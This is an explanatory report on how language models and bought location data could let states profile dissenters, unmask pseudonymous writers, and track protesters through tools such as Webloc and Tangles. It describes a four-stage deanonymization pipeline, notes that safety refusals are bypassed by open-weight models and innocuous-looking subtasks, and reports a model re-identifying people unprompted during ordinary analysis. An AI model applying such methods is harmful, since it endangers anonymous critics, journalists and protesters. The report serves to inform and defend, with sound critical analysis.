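In the classic demonstration, from 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues reduced people's Facebook Likes to a smaller set of features and fed these into regression models. According to a summary of a talk on the work, published by the Data Science Lab, the model distinguished Democrats from Republicans "in 85% of cases". This figure is a ranking score called the area under the curve (AUC), not the share of people classified correctly. It means that if someone picks one Democrat and one Republican at random, there is an 85% chance that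 the model gives the Republican the more Republican score, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Classifying people one at a time is harder than picking out the Republican from a pair that contains exactly one. If the two parties are equally large and their members' scores follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 85% means the model classifies about 77% of people correctly. The AUC also leaves out everyone who supports neither party.

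Location data poses an extra problem because few datasets contain both people's movements and their views. Transport researchers have tried to learn from travel surveys, which pair trip diaries with age, income and household details, but *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025) describes predicting such traits from movement alone as relatively underdeveloped. A state could make its own labels from arrest records, but a model trained on them might predict whom the police tend to arrest instead of who organises protests.

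### Language models need no labelled examples

A large language model doesn't need to be trained on labelled examples for this task, because it has already learned from an enormous amount of text which words, places and tastes tend to go together. An analyst gives it someone's posts and asks for the author's age or party, and it usually gives reasons with its answer. The analyst still needs labelled examples to find out how often the answers are right, but can now use the model without checking its accuracy.

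*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that language models can infer personal attributes from what people write. In one example, a commenter complained of getting stuck at a junction while waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer was from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. The researchers tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles for eight attributes, including age, income and location. Accuracy reached about 85% for a model's first guess and 95% when any of its first three guesses counted. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took far less time.

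The 85% figure is weak evidence of how well models can infer dissent, since politics and religion were not among the eight attributes. The test also favoured the models in some ways. The researchers drew the comments from forums likely to contain personal information, and they wrote the labels themselves after reading the profiles. People whose profiles revealed nothing therefore had no labels, so the model's guesses about them could not be counted as wrong.

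In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to guess the party of 3,511 Debate.org members who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and of about 2,000 Reddit users whose party the researchers had inferred from popular comments in partisan forums. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

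The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found):

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

The score is an average over the two parties, so random guessing gets about 0.5 and a perfect system gets 1. GPT-4o scored 0.65 from a single Debate.org argument and 0.62 from a single user's comments in one Reddit forum. The best conventional classifiers, which, unlike GPT-4o, needed labelled examples, scored 0.61 on Debate.org and 0.58 on Reddit.

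Combining a person's texts improved the guesses considerably. The researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and counted only its most confident guesses about each person. Using texts on subjects other than politics, GPT-4o then scored 0.80 on Reddit and 0.69 on Debate.org. Texts about religion, science and health revealed more than texts about sport, music, films and fashion. The models also picked up on cultural references that have become politicised, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla.

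The 0.80 result on Reddit probably overstates how well the method would work on the general public. The researchers chose users whom fellow partisans had repeatedly upvoted, who are likely easier to classify than people with mixed views, and the choice was only between two parties. *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (2026) reports more modest results for a method in which one model condenses a user's old posts into a profile and another uses the profile to judge their political stance. Average accuracy with the best profiles was 63.4%.

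### Inference from advertisements and phone contents

Posts are mostly public, while brokers sell data on apps, places and interests. Two recent studies used data closer to this, though neither got it from a broker.

In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tried to profile people from the advertisements they see. Facebook's systems choose advertisements partly by what they predict about a user, so the advertisements may reveal those predictions. The researchers had more than 435,000 advertisements that 891 Australian volunteers had seen on Facebook, along with the volunteers' answers to a questionnaire. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to describe each advertisement, summarise what each browsing session suggested about the user, and combine the summaries into a profile.

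With a prompt about Australian culture, the model named the right party for 41.6% of people, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five options. Its F1 score for party was only 26%, which suggests it did poorly on supporters of some parties. It did much better on gender, at 76%.

Newer models did not clearly improve on this. In a test on 100 single sessions, GPT-5 identified the party in 25%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 31% and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash in 32%. Six human annotators averaged 25%. With so few sessions, the differences could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached only 35% across all the single sessions in the dataset, so more data about each person seems to matter more here than a newer model.

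In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app that 465 people installed on their phones. It uploaded ten photos, calendar entries, contacts and current location to open Llama models, which produced five inferences about each person. The participants rated 48.8% of these accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. For comparison, the researchers cite an earlier finding that major brokers got people's combined age and gender group right 24.4% of the time.

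These numbers aren't a success rate for political or religious inference. Only 2.4% of the inferences concerned politics and 4.5% religion, and the system chose which inferences to present, so it could leave out people it couldn't infer anything about. Brokers' location files also don't normally include photos or calendars.

The models' explanations are more useful. In one case, the model guessed that someone was a Democrat from the neighbourhood's voting history. In another, it inferred that someone was a Mormon because organisation names in their contact list included a term common in that church. Unlike a contact list, a neighbourhood's votes are mostly evidence about other people. The system made many of its mistakes about income the same way, by assuming that people in rich areas were rich. Judging people by their neighbourhood is a serious weakness for a state looking for dissenters,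 because a government critic in a loyal district would look loyal.

### Overconfident models and trusting analysts

A wrong guess does less harm if the analyst knows it is doubtful. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o's least confident guesses were about as good as a coin toss, while its most confident ones had F1 scores above 0.8. An analyst could therefore keep only the most confident guesses.

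A model can rank its answers well and still exaggerate how likely each one is to be right. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun and Li (2025) had five language models solve reasoning problems and state their confidence in their answers. All five overestimated their chance of being right, by 20% to 60%. Their overconfidence grew sharply relative to people's as their confidence fell. The problems had definite answers and did not involve anyone's beliefs, so these figures may not apply to political profiling, but they are a good reason to test a model's stated probabilities before relying on them.

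Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer more than the evidence justifies, may keep the people who read the output from correcting for this. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* argues that incentives in an intelligence agency could make this bias worse, because an analyst may expect more blame for ignoring a flag that proves right than for acting on one that proves wrong. The article does not measure how analysts behave, but the incentive is plausible, since a missed attack leads to an inquiry and a mistaken watchlist entry may never come to light.

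The article also points out that analysts can now ask open-ended questions, such as who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against ICE. They can't check the answer until the protest happens, and even then, someone who was likely to go may have stayed home for personal reasons.

### Searching a whole city or only a protest

The share of flags that are false depends heavily on how rare the target group is. Suppose a city has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 1,000 organise protests. A model that finds 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 900 organisers and 49,950 other people. Of the 50,850 people flagged, 900 are organisers, a precision of 1.8%.

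Now suppose the agency first buys location data and applies the same model only to 5,000 phones seen at protests, 500 of which belong to organisers. The model correctly flags 450 of the organisers' phones and wrongly flags 225 others. Its precision is now 67%, although the model is no better than before.

The reason is clearest in terms of odds:

**odds after a flag = odds before × (share of organisers flagged / share of others flagged)**

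The fraction on the right is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18, in both cases. In the city, the odds that a given adult is an organiser start at 1 to 999, and multiplying by 18 raises them to only about 1 to 56. Among the protest phones, the odds start at 1 to 9, and multiplying by 18 raises them to 2 to 1 in favour.

Most of the improvement comes from the geofence, which raises the share of organisers 100-fold, from 0.1% to 10%. The model then raises it to 67%. Location data can therefore make a weak inference usable.

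A model that finds 90% of organisers and wrongly flags 5% of other people is also much better than the models in the political studies. The table adds a weaker model that finds 70% of organisers and wrongly flags 30% of other people. If the two groups were the same size, this model would have an F1 score of 0.7, close to GPT-4o's result on Debate.org.

| People searched | Model | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
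|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 adults | Finds 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 5,000 protest phones | Finds 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 450 | 225 | 67% |
| 1,000,000 adults | Finds 70%, wrongly flags 30% | 700 | 299,700 | 0.2% |
| 5,000 protest phones | Finds 70%, wrongly flags 30% | 350 | 1,350 | 21% |

The weaker model is useless when run on the whole city. When run on only the protest phones, it still gives an agency a list of 1,700 names, about one in five of them organisers, which is short enough for investigators to work through.

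The 67% precision is probably too high even for the better model, because people at a protest resemble organisers more than the average adult does. They go to the same rallies and may use the same apps. If this raised the model's false-flag rate within the crowd from 5% to 20%, the model would wrongly flag 900 people and its precision would fall to 33%. An agency could regain some precision by looking only at phones that had appeared at several protests.

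Narrowing the search to the 5,000 phones also misses half of the city's organisers, perhaps because they stayed away, left their phones at home or use apps whose data nobody sells. The better model therefore finds only 45% of all organisers, or 450 people. That may be enough for an agency that wants to disrupt a movement, but it may not be for one that has to find a particular person.

### Whether false flags make the method useless

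The city-wide search is useless for fair policing. It flags about 55 other people for every organiser, and organising a lawful protest is not grounds for suspicion anyway. Even at 67% precision, a third of the people the police visited would have been flagged by mistake. A police force that had to justify each visit to a judge could not rely on such a list.

A state that wants to intimidate its critics may mind these errors less, because the 225 people whom the model wrongly flags among the protest phones are mostly protesters too. A visit to one of them still frightens someone the state wants to keep from protesting. Some consequences also take little effort to impose on many people. Just Security mentions extra scrutiny at the border, a place on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge, and the refusal of immigration benefits.

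Low precision does not necessarily weaken the threat either, because someone deciding whether to organise a protest will care about how much it raises their own risk. Under the better model, organising raises the chance of being flagged from 5% to 90%, even in the city-wide search, where precision is 1.8%. The base-rate calculation is therefore a strong argument that the method is unfair, but a much weaker one that it could not suppress dissent.

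A state that aims to intimidate can act against only so many people. If it can visit 1,000 of the 50,850 people flagged across the city and picks them at random, an organiser's chance of a visit is under 2%. Only 675 of the phones at the protest are flagged, so it could visit all of their owners. Such a state also gains from buying location data, because it can concentrate its threats on people who turned out.

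Indiscriminate punishment can also backfire. If a government punishes people who stay at home nearly as often as those who march, staying at home offers little protection. A government that relied on the weaker model would have this problem, since the model would flag 30% of people with no part in organising.

States have kept files on large numbers of lawful protesters without this technology. According to Just Security, a US Army programme during the Vietnam War called CONUS Intel used about 1,500 agents, monitored and infiltrated civil rights, anti-war and women's groups, and held files on at least 100,000 Americans. Bought data and software could greatly reduce the labour involved, though an informer inside a group learns things that phone records don't contain.

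### Whether surveillance keeps people from protesting

Surveillance can deter people only if they know about it or suspect it. The people Mobilewalla tracked in May 2020 did not know, so its tracking cannot have kept them away that weekend, but the report could have affected later protests. Saira Hussain, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, told BuzzFeed News that people might stay away if they feared that the government would get the data. In August 2020, four members of Congress asked the company about its surveillance of protesters, according to *Warren, Maloney, Wyden, DeSaulnier Probe Data Broker's Collection of Data* (2020), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

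The FTC also alleged that Mobilewalla's sale of location data had discouraged, or was likely to discourage, people from exercising their First Amendment rights, which include free speech and assembly. Its complaint gives no figures for this and doesn't identify anyone who stayed away from a protest because of the company.

The experiment by Radway and colleagues offers some evidence that people change their behaviour when they see what software can infer about them. The researchers asked participants, before and after they saw the inferences, how comfortable they would be sharing photos, contacts, calendars and location with a social media company. Comfort fell for all four, most for photos. About 52% said they would change how they grant permissions, while 28% said they would not. Thirteen people said they had become more comfortable.

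This supports one step in the argument for a chilling effect, that people react to inferences about themselves, but it does not show that they would give up speaking or marching. Missing a protest is a much bigger sacrifice than refusing an app access to photos, because it means giving up something a person may care about deeply. The participants also reported only what they intended to do, and some may have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers.

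A protester can also respond by leaving the phone at home, which would reduce the data without reducing the crowd. A fall in the number of phones at protests would therefore be poor evidence that people were afraid to attend. Counting the crowds, or asking people who stayed away why they did, would provide better evidence.

The effect may also depend on whether people believe the government is using bought data against protesters. In a letter, Wyden, Espaillat and colleagues asked the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security to investigate whether ICE and other parts of the department had used location data to investigate Americans for protesting against ICE or monitoring its operations. The letter does not establish that this happened, but people have to decide whether to attend a protest without knowing whether it did.

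## Language models that match anonymous writing to named people

Location records can place someone at a protest, but what they write online is usually a better guide to what they think. People who criticise a government often write under a pseudonym. Most were protected by the effort it took to identify them, since an investigator had to read hundreds of posts, collect the clues and look for a person who fitted them all. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this work language models can do.

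### Naming the person behind an account

The researchers first gave the whole job to an agent, a language model that can search the web and choose its own searches. They tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own pages on the professional network LinkedIn. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and personal web addresses. The agent then tried to identify the user from the summary.

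It correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67%. It gave a wrong name 25 times and mostly gave no name for the rest, so its precision was 90%. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

Results on Reddit were less consistent. The agent named 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong answers, but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice in a software engineering forum, with one wrong answer. Many of the engineers had written about their field in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project.

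The researchers also tried the agent on people whose names they did not know. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews in which 125 scientists described how they used AI, with some identifying details removed. The researchers ran the agent on the interviews of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and it proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers judged nine of these correct and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted the scientists' public profiles. They caution that they cannot fully verify the accuracy, because they had no list of the scientists' real names to check against. Scientists are unusually easy to look up, because their papers link detailed descriptions of projects to names.

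### Matching accounts in four stages

It is hard to tell how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from the search engine, so the researchers also built a fixed four-stage procedure that compares one set of profiles with another.

In the "extract" stage, a language model summarises what someone's posts reveal about them, such as their city, job and hobbies. In the "search" stage, software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target's. In the "reason" stage, a model compares these candidates with the target and picks the most likely match. In the "calibrate" stage, models score or rank the proposed matches by plausibility, and the operator keeps only those above a cut-off.

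In the main test, each method was given 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. This is the reverse of the agent's task, and it resembles the problem of a government that has a list of known activists and wants to find out what they write under other names. The table shows each method's recall, meaning the share of the 987 people it matched correctly, at two levels of precision.

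| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method, adapted from the Netflix experiment | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by embeddings only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search followed by reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The rise from 0.1% to 45.1% overstates the advantage of language models, because the classical method was poorly suited to the task. It was designed for tables of ratings and dates, but here had to compare people on 332 attributes such as employers and programming languages. The gain from the reasoning stage, which doubles recall at 90% precision and raises it tenfold at 99%, is more informative. In its discussion of pool size, the paper gives a lower figure of 33.0% for reasoning at 99% precision, apparently for the same 89,000 candidates, and does not explain the difference.

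Reasoning was much less effective when the models had only opinions about films to work with. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films in both the site's main film forum and a smaller one, and treated each person's posts in the two forums as separate accounts. At 99% precision, recall was only 2.8%. Nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both forums, and at 90% precision the method matched 3.1% of them, compared with 48.1% of users who had mentioned ten or more films in both.

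A third test split each person's Reddit history into an earlier and a later part, with a one-year gap between them. The full procedure searched for 5,000 users among 10,000 candidates and had a recall of 67% at 90% precision and 38% at 99% precision. Someone who abandons an account and opens another may therefore still be traceable if they keep writing about the same town, job and hobbies.

### Test users who were not hiding

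Researchers can check a match only if they already know who the writer is, and they mostly know this for people who haven't hidden their identity. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and even after the clean-up, their profiles could still include universities, local businesses and the names of colleagues. Someone who feared arrest would probably leave such details out. A reader of the authors' LessWrong summary of *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* raised this objection, asking whether the results would hold for people who were trying to stay anonymous. The split Reddit accounts have a similar problem, since their owners had no reason to make the two halves look different.

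Lermen and colleagues accept that their results may overstate recall in the real world. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same there, because a well-calibrated system gives no name when a profile contains too little information.

Even if that is true, precision would fall. Suppose a system examines 10,000 accounts and names the right person for 4,500 and the wrong person for 50, so about 99% of its names are right. If the account owners are more careful and recall falls to a tenth of that level, the system gives 450 right names and the same 50 wrong ones, and precision falls to 90%. If recall falls to a hundredth, it gives 45 right names and 50 wrong ones. An agency that relied on the published precision would then be wrong about most of the people it named.

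### Larger pools and missing matches

A state might have to search far more than 89,000 people. At 90% precision, recall with reasoning fell from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to these results:

**recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)**

Recall falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of candidates. The trend line predicts 45% recall among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million, though the second figure is for a pool over a thousand times larger than any tested. A similar line for the split Reddit histories predicts about 35% recall among a million candidates, which the paper describes as a coarse extrapolation.

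All these figures assume that the right person is somewhere in the pool. In practice, the writer may be missing from the agency's files, and the system should then give no name. The paper shows how precision depends on this:

**precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)**

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is in the pool. Of those accounts, T is the share that the system matches correctly, and W is the share that it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of accounts whose owner is not in the pool that the system names anyway. When π is small, the system can give more wrong names than right ones, as in the city-wide search for protest organisers.

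The paper reports that recall stays at about 9% at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 has a match. This is probably its weakest result. The test included only about 5,000 accounts without a match, and a single wrong name among them would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%. The result therefore depends on a cut-off at which the system named no one for any of these accounts. But zero errors in 5,000 attempts is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%, at which fewer than 2% of the names would be right. The paper notes that its estimates vary widely when matches are rare.

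The method is therefore more dangerous when an agency can narrow the pool of candidates first. If someone posts anonymously about a ministry's internal affairs, the pool may be a few thousand employees, and the writer is very likely to be among them.

### Later tests and newer models

Other groups have repeated the interview experiment with similar results. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) identified six of the scientists using their own agent. An earlier study by Tianshi Li had also identified six, but nobody outside the two teams can tell whether they were the same people. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews Anthropic had published, most of them with people in other occupations. They counted a match only if repeated runs produced the same name, and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. Repeating the runs filters out random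 errors, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

Wen and Li had a model write 822 interviews using public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so that the correct answers were known. The best set-ups identified about 48% of these people. In the six strongest set-ups with web search, 89% to 97% of the answers the models marked as high-confidence were correct. On average, models confidently and correctly identified 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, who share credits with large casts. These people all had a public presence online, so the results are weak evidence of how easily a model could identify someone without one.

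Two of the best models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. A government could use them without a technology company seeing what it was doing.

The newest models can sometimes name a writer without searching the web. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. The reviews had never been public, so the models could not have memorised them. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, correctly named the reviewer in 55% of cases. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

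The model's success depended on its existing knowledge of the person's writing. It named none of the reviewers its output described as unknown to it. On Reddit, it gave the right username for 31% of comments overall. The figure was 69% for comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, and 2% for comments by people with no recent activity there. Linking a username to a legal name would take another step.

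This puts journalists, academics and prolific bloggers at particular risk if they also publish anonymously. A nurse who has never published under her own name is at little risk from this method, although an agent with web search might still find her through the details she mentions. The risk is growing quickly. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months before Fable 5.2, identified only 17% of the Reddit comments.

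### Defences for anonymous writers

Removing names from a text protects anonymity less than people might expect. Wen and Li tested defences on 143 of their interviews, in each of which at least one model had already identified the interviewee. The table shows the share that models still identified, both on average over 12 set-ups and for Kimi K3.

| Defence | Average | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
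| Remove named people, places and organisations | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Remove names and paraphrase the rest | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Remove passages that a specially trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Instruct the attacking model not to identify anyone | 21.6% | 7.0% |

The last defence has the best results in the table but is useless against a state that writes its own instructions. False details are more promising because writers can add them on their own. But the details have to be consistent, because several models treated contradictions as transcription errors and still gave the right name.

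Paraphrasing had mixed results in other tests. It can hide someone's style, but it leaves most of what they wrote about. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of peer reviews that six researchers had contributed privately, the accuracy of two attacking models fell from about 41% to 15%. For Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 17% to 10%. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) found that rewriting tools had a negligible effect on matching chatbot conversations to the people who wrote them.

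Writing less under any one name is probably more effective. Joshua Swanson, who co-wrote the February study, advised readers of the newsletter wjamesau to use new accounts for truly sensitive posts. The film experiment supports this, since people with little overlap between their accounts were hard to match. A new account offers less protection once it has a long history of its own.

Technology companies can do less. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit bulk access to posts, but their own Reddit data came from public archives, and new limits would not remove those copies. AI companies could make their models refuse to identify people. But the four-stage procedure consists of tasks such as summarising and ranking, which look innocent on their own, and no company can monitor an open-weight model on a government's own computers.

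### What lower costs change for a state

A skilled investigator could have used the same clues. Lermen and colleagues attribute the change mainly to cost, and say their agent did in minutes what could take a person hours. Running the agent on 100,000 accounts at $1 to $4 each would cost $100,000 to $400,000. If an investigator needed three hours per account, the same work would take about 150 people a full year. An agency would no longer have to decide which writers were worth the effort of identifying.

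States can often identify an account's owner by ordering the platform to name them. But the platform may be in another country, or the law may require a judge's approval. An agency that matches public posts to people can avoid both obstacles without alerting the platform.

A state may also have better data to match against than the researchers did. The LinkedIn profiles mainly supplied information about jobs and education, and a government may hold much of this in tax, employment and university records. The paper lists surveillance of dissidents, journalists and activists as a possible use, but it does not report that any government has used the method this way.

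### Joining posts to bought records

The February study used public posts and profiles, along with the published interviews. Lermen and colleagues did not test whether an agency could link the study's matches to location or purchase records from a broker.

If the agency already has the right name, tracing the writer's movements may be simple. It could use a broker's list of names and advertising IDs to find the writer's phone, then look up where the phone has been. Ordinary database software can do this. The language model would supply the name, and if the name were wrong, the agency would get an accurate record of where an innocent person had been.

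An agency could also try to match the posts directly to a phone. Someone who mentions a delayed train on Monday and a concert on Friday has given two places and times, and a few more might single out one device. This could work even if nothing in the posts would lead a web search to the writer's name. The model would have to infer accurate places and times from vague remarks, and the phone's location records would have to cover those times.

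In the closest experiment, Ko and colleagues gave models pairs of invented tables and asked them to find the one person who appeared in both. When the shared clues were times and places, GPT-5 succeeded in 18 of 20 cases and Claude 4.5 in 17. When asked for ordinary analysis, with no mention of identifying anyone, Claude 4.5 still made the link in 14. The experiment shows that models can follow the reasoning, but each table had only ten rows. A broker's file may cover millions of phones, so the results are weak evidence of how often models would be right at that scale.

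The same researchers also used real search histories, which resemble the browsing histories brokers sell. The internet company AOL had released them in 2006 without users' names. After removing histories in which people had plainly identified themselves, the team selected 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. For ten of these, an agent with web access proposed names that the researchers could corroborate from public sources. This is not a success rate for browsing data in general, because the researchers chose histories rich in clues and had no list of true names. It does show that a model can sometimes get from a commercial record of someone's online activity to a name without any posts.

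## Webloc and Tangles, search tools sold to police and intelligence services

Penlink sells two tools that can be used to match online posts to phones. Tangles searches social media and other websites, and Webloc searches phone locations. Cobwebs Technologies, an Israeli company founded in 2015 by former members of Israeli special forces and intelligence units, developed both. The investment firm Spire Capital bought Cobwebs in 2023 and merged it with Penlink, which Spire also owned.

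The makers have published very little about Webloc. Cobwebs announced it in 2020 and soon took down the web page describing it. By 2026, Penlink's website mentioned it only once, in connection with a training course. Citizen Lab therefore based its April 2026 report mainly on leaked sales documents, contracts and procurement records.

### Finding and following phones

The most detailed of these documents is a technical proposal from February 2021. EyeTech Solutions, a Mexican reseller, wrote it for El Salvador's National Civil Police and included screenshots of Webloc in use.

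An analyst without a suspect can draw a geofence and choose a period, and Webloc lists the phones that its data places there. The analyst can also search for phones that were in two or more areas. Roy Boyd, the sheriff of Goliad County in Texas, described such a search to the *Texas Observer*. His officers had a shop receipt and were looking for a driver they suspected of carrying undocumented immigrants. An analyst searched Webloc for phones that had been at both the shop and an immigration checkpoint, and found six. Boyd did not say whether this led to an arrest.

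The analyst can then select one phone and see where else it has been. One screenshot shows a person's route from Germany through Austria to Hungary. Another shows a man in Abu Dhabi with 141 apps on his phone, some of which sent 81 GPS positions in five days. Vendors pick good examples, and many phones in the data probably have far fewer records.

To find out who owns a phone, an analyst can open a heat map of where it usually is by day and by night. EyeTech told the Salvadoran police that they could safely deduce the owner's home and workplace from such a map, and that the names of the Wi-Fi networks a phone connects to can reveal a surname or an employer. It said Webloc's purpose was to identify the person behind a device, and suggested sending "ground forces" to a suspect's location.

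Webloc can also send an alert when a monitored phone appears in a new place or when a new phone enters an area. Release notes from September 2022 describe a tool that looks for connections between phones based on the places they have visited. For an agency interested in a protest movement, this could be more useful than any one person's location history, because it may reveal who meets whom. It could also connect two strangers who take the same train and work in the same building.

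In 2021, Webloc also had a profile for each phone, which could include the owner's age group, gender and language, the installed apps, and whether the owner was a parent, traveller or gamer. The example in the Salvadoran proposal is a man in Hungary aged 18 to 24, whom advertisers had classed as a commuter interested in basketball and luxury goods. An analyst could use these details to narrow a list of phones, but Citizen Lab does not describe a search that starts from a trait and returns everyone who has it.

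### The size and age of the data

The best-known figure for Webloc's size, 500 million devices worldwide, comes from the Salvadoran proposal. It counts devices that Webloc had located at least once in a month. A phone located once counts the same as one located a hundred times a day, so the figure does not measure how many people a customer could follow. Coverage also varied by region. Citizen Lab could not assess how complete or accurate the data is now.

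More recent figures come from Bloomberg, which reviewed company documents for a November 2026 investigation. *Another Way Police Are Locating People from Their Smartphones* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's description of the tool. The table shows how the claims have changed.

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 500 million devices located at least once a month | Proposal to El Salvador's police, 2021 |
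| New data every 4 to 24 hours | The same proposal and a Vietnamese specification, 2021 |
| Three years of history | Contract document for a US law enforcement agency, 2023 |
| 12 months of history, with hourly updates | Company documents described by Bloomberg, 2026 |

The shorter history may mean that Penlink now has less old data, or only that customers buy different packages. Hourly updates would matter more to someone at a demonstration, because police could look up the phones in a square while the crowd was still there. In 2021 they might have had to wait until the next day.

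### What Tangles adds

A Tangles user can search for a person's accounts by name, email address, phone number or username. The software gathers information on what the person posts, whom they interact with and which events they attend, and the user can save the results as a "target card". Its sources include Facebook, TikTok, Reddit, Telegram groups, the dating app Tinder and the payment service Venmo. It can also extract locations from posts and photographs, and identify groups of people by their shared friends or workplaces.

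Webloc is an add-on to Tangles that requires a separate licence. *Victory! Pen-Link's Police Tools Are Not Secret* (Trujillo and Lipton, 2025) describes records that the sheriff's office of San Joaquin County, California, released in a legal settlement. The office paid $180,000 for two years of Tangles. According to Citizen Lab, the price quote offered Webloc as an option, but the purchase order did not list it. A Tangles contract is therefore weak evidence that an agency has access to phone locations.

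An analyst with both tools might use Tangles to find out when a campaign group is meeting, then use Webloc to list the phones at the meeting and follow one of them home. If another source names someone at that address, Tangles can then find that person's posts and friends. The analyst can also start with a named person and find their phone, if they already know where the person lives.

The documents do not describe an automatic link between a Tangles profile and a phone in Webloc. A 2021 US Navy contract document comes closest, with a promise to connect a person's "virtual and physical patterns of life". It also mentions importing "cellular data dumps", which probably means records from phone companies. If analysts have to make the link themselves, how many people an agency can profile depends partly on how many analysts it has.

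### The functions described as AI

Tangles has most of the functions that the companies and their customers call AI, including recognising faces, objects and landmarks in pictures, reading text in images and processing written language. *Orbán's Spying Kit Revealed* (Panyi, 2026), an article in the investigative outlet VSquare, describes a package called "Full AI" found in Hungarian procurement records. The package apparently combines face recognition and language processing with "automated insight generation". Penlink also sells CoAnalyst, which uses generative AI to answer an investigator's questions about large sets of data.

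Neither Panyi nor Citizen Lab could report which models these products use, what data the developers trained them on or how often they are wrong. It is also unclear whether CoAnalyst can search Webloc's data. If it can, an officer could ask in plain language who was at both of two protests and get an answer without working with maps.

Webloc's main functions don't need machine learning. Ordinary database software can list the phones in an area, find those that were in two areas and work out where a phone spends its nights. In a 2025 document, Penlink claims that Webloc "generates demographic insights" and provides "detailed identity and lifestyle pattern resolution". This could mean that a trained model predicts people's traits, or that the software looks up the average income in the district where a phone spends the night. Webloc is therefore good evidence that states buy data that could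 be used for AI profiling, but it provides little evidence that they already use AI to infer people's beliefs from that data.

### El Salvador and Hungary

In December 2020, El Salvador's police paid $680,000 for Tangles, Webloc and Lynx, a tool for running fake social media accounts. The Salvadoran news site *El Faro* found that the police used the tools from at least January 2021 to January 2022. Citizen Lab found no later contract but could not rule one out. While the police had these tools, someone was using the spyware Pegasus against at least 22 of *El Faro*'s staff. Neither *El Faro* nor Citizen Lab reports that the police also used Webloc against journalists.

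Hungary was the first European country confirmed to use such a tool. According to Panyi, at least three of its civilian intelligence agencies had used Cobwebs products since about early 2022. One of them, the Constitution Protection Office, handles domestic intelligence. In March 2026, weeks before a parliamentary election, the Special Service for National Security bought dozens of Tangles licences and renewed six Webloc licences, each covering one workstation. Six workstations would be enough to follow many chosen people, but too few for analysts to examine the whole country by hand.

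Hungary classifies its intelligence purchases, so Panyi relied on documents and anonymous sources. Citizen Lab checked some of the documents. It also found a server in Hungary whose name suggests that it ran Webloc. The server first appeared in February 2022, about when the agencies are thought to have started using the software.

Panyi's sources feared that the agencies could use Webloc to monitor opposition figures and journalists, especially as no independent court oversees intelligence collection in Hungary. They had no direct evidence that this had happened. Their fear is reasonable, because the phones of an opposition politician and of Hungarian journalists, including Panyi, had already been targets of Pegasus.

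Days after Viktor Orbán's government lost the April 2026 election, the head of Hungary's data protection authority told *Goulash* that the authority had not known about Webloc and would investigate (Panyi, 2026).

### Customers in the United States

The US customers range from the military to a county sheriff. The table shows some that Citizen Lab confirmed and the years they had Webloc.

| Customer | Years | Details |
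|---|---|---|
| ICE | 2025–26 | Webloc and Tangles licences worth up to $2.3 million |
| Office of Naval Intelligence | 2021–22 | Annual Webloc licences |
| Army Space and Missile Defense Command | 2022–23 | Bought through a defence contractor |
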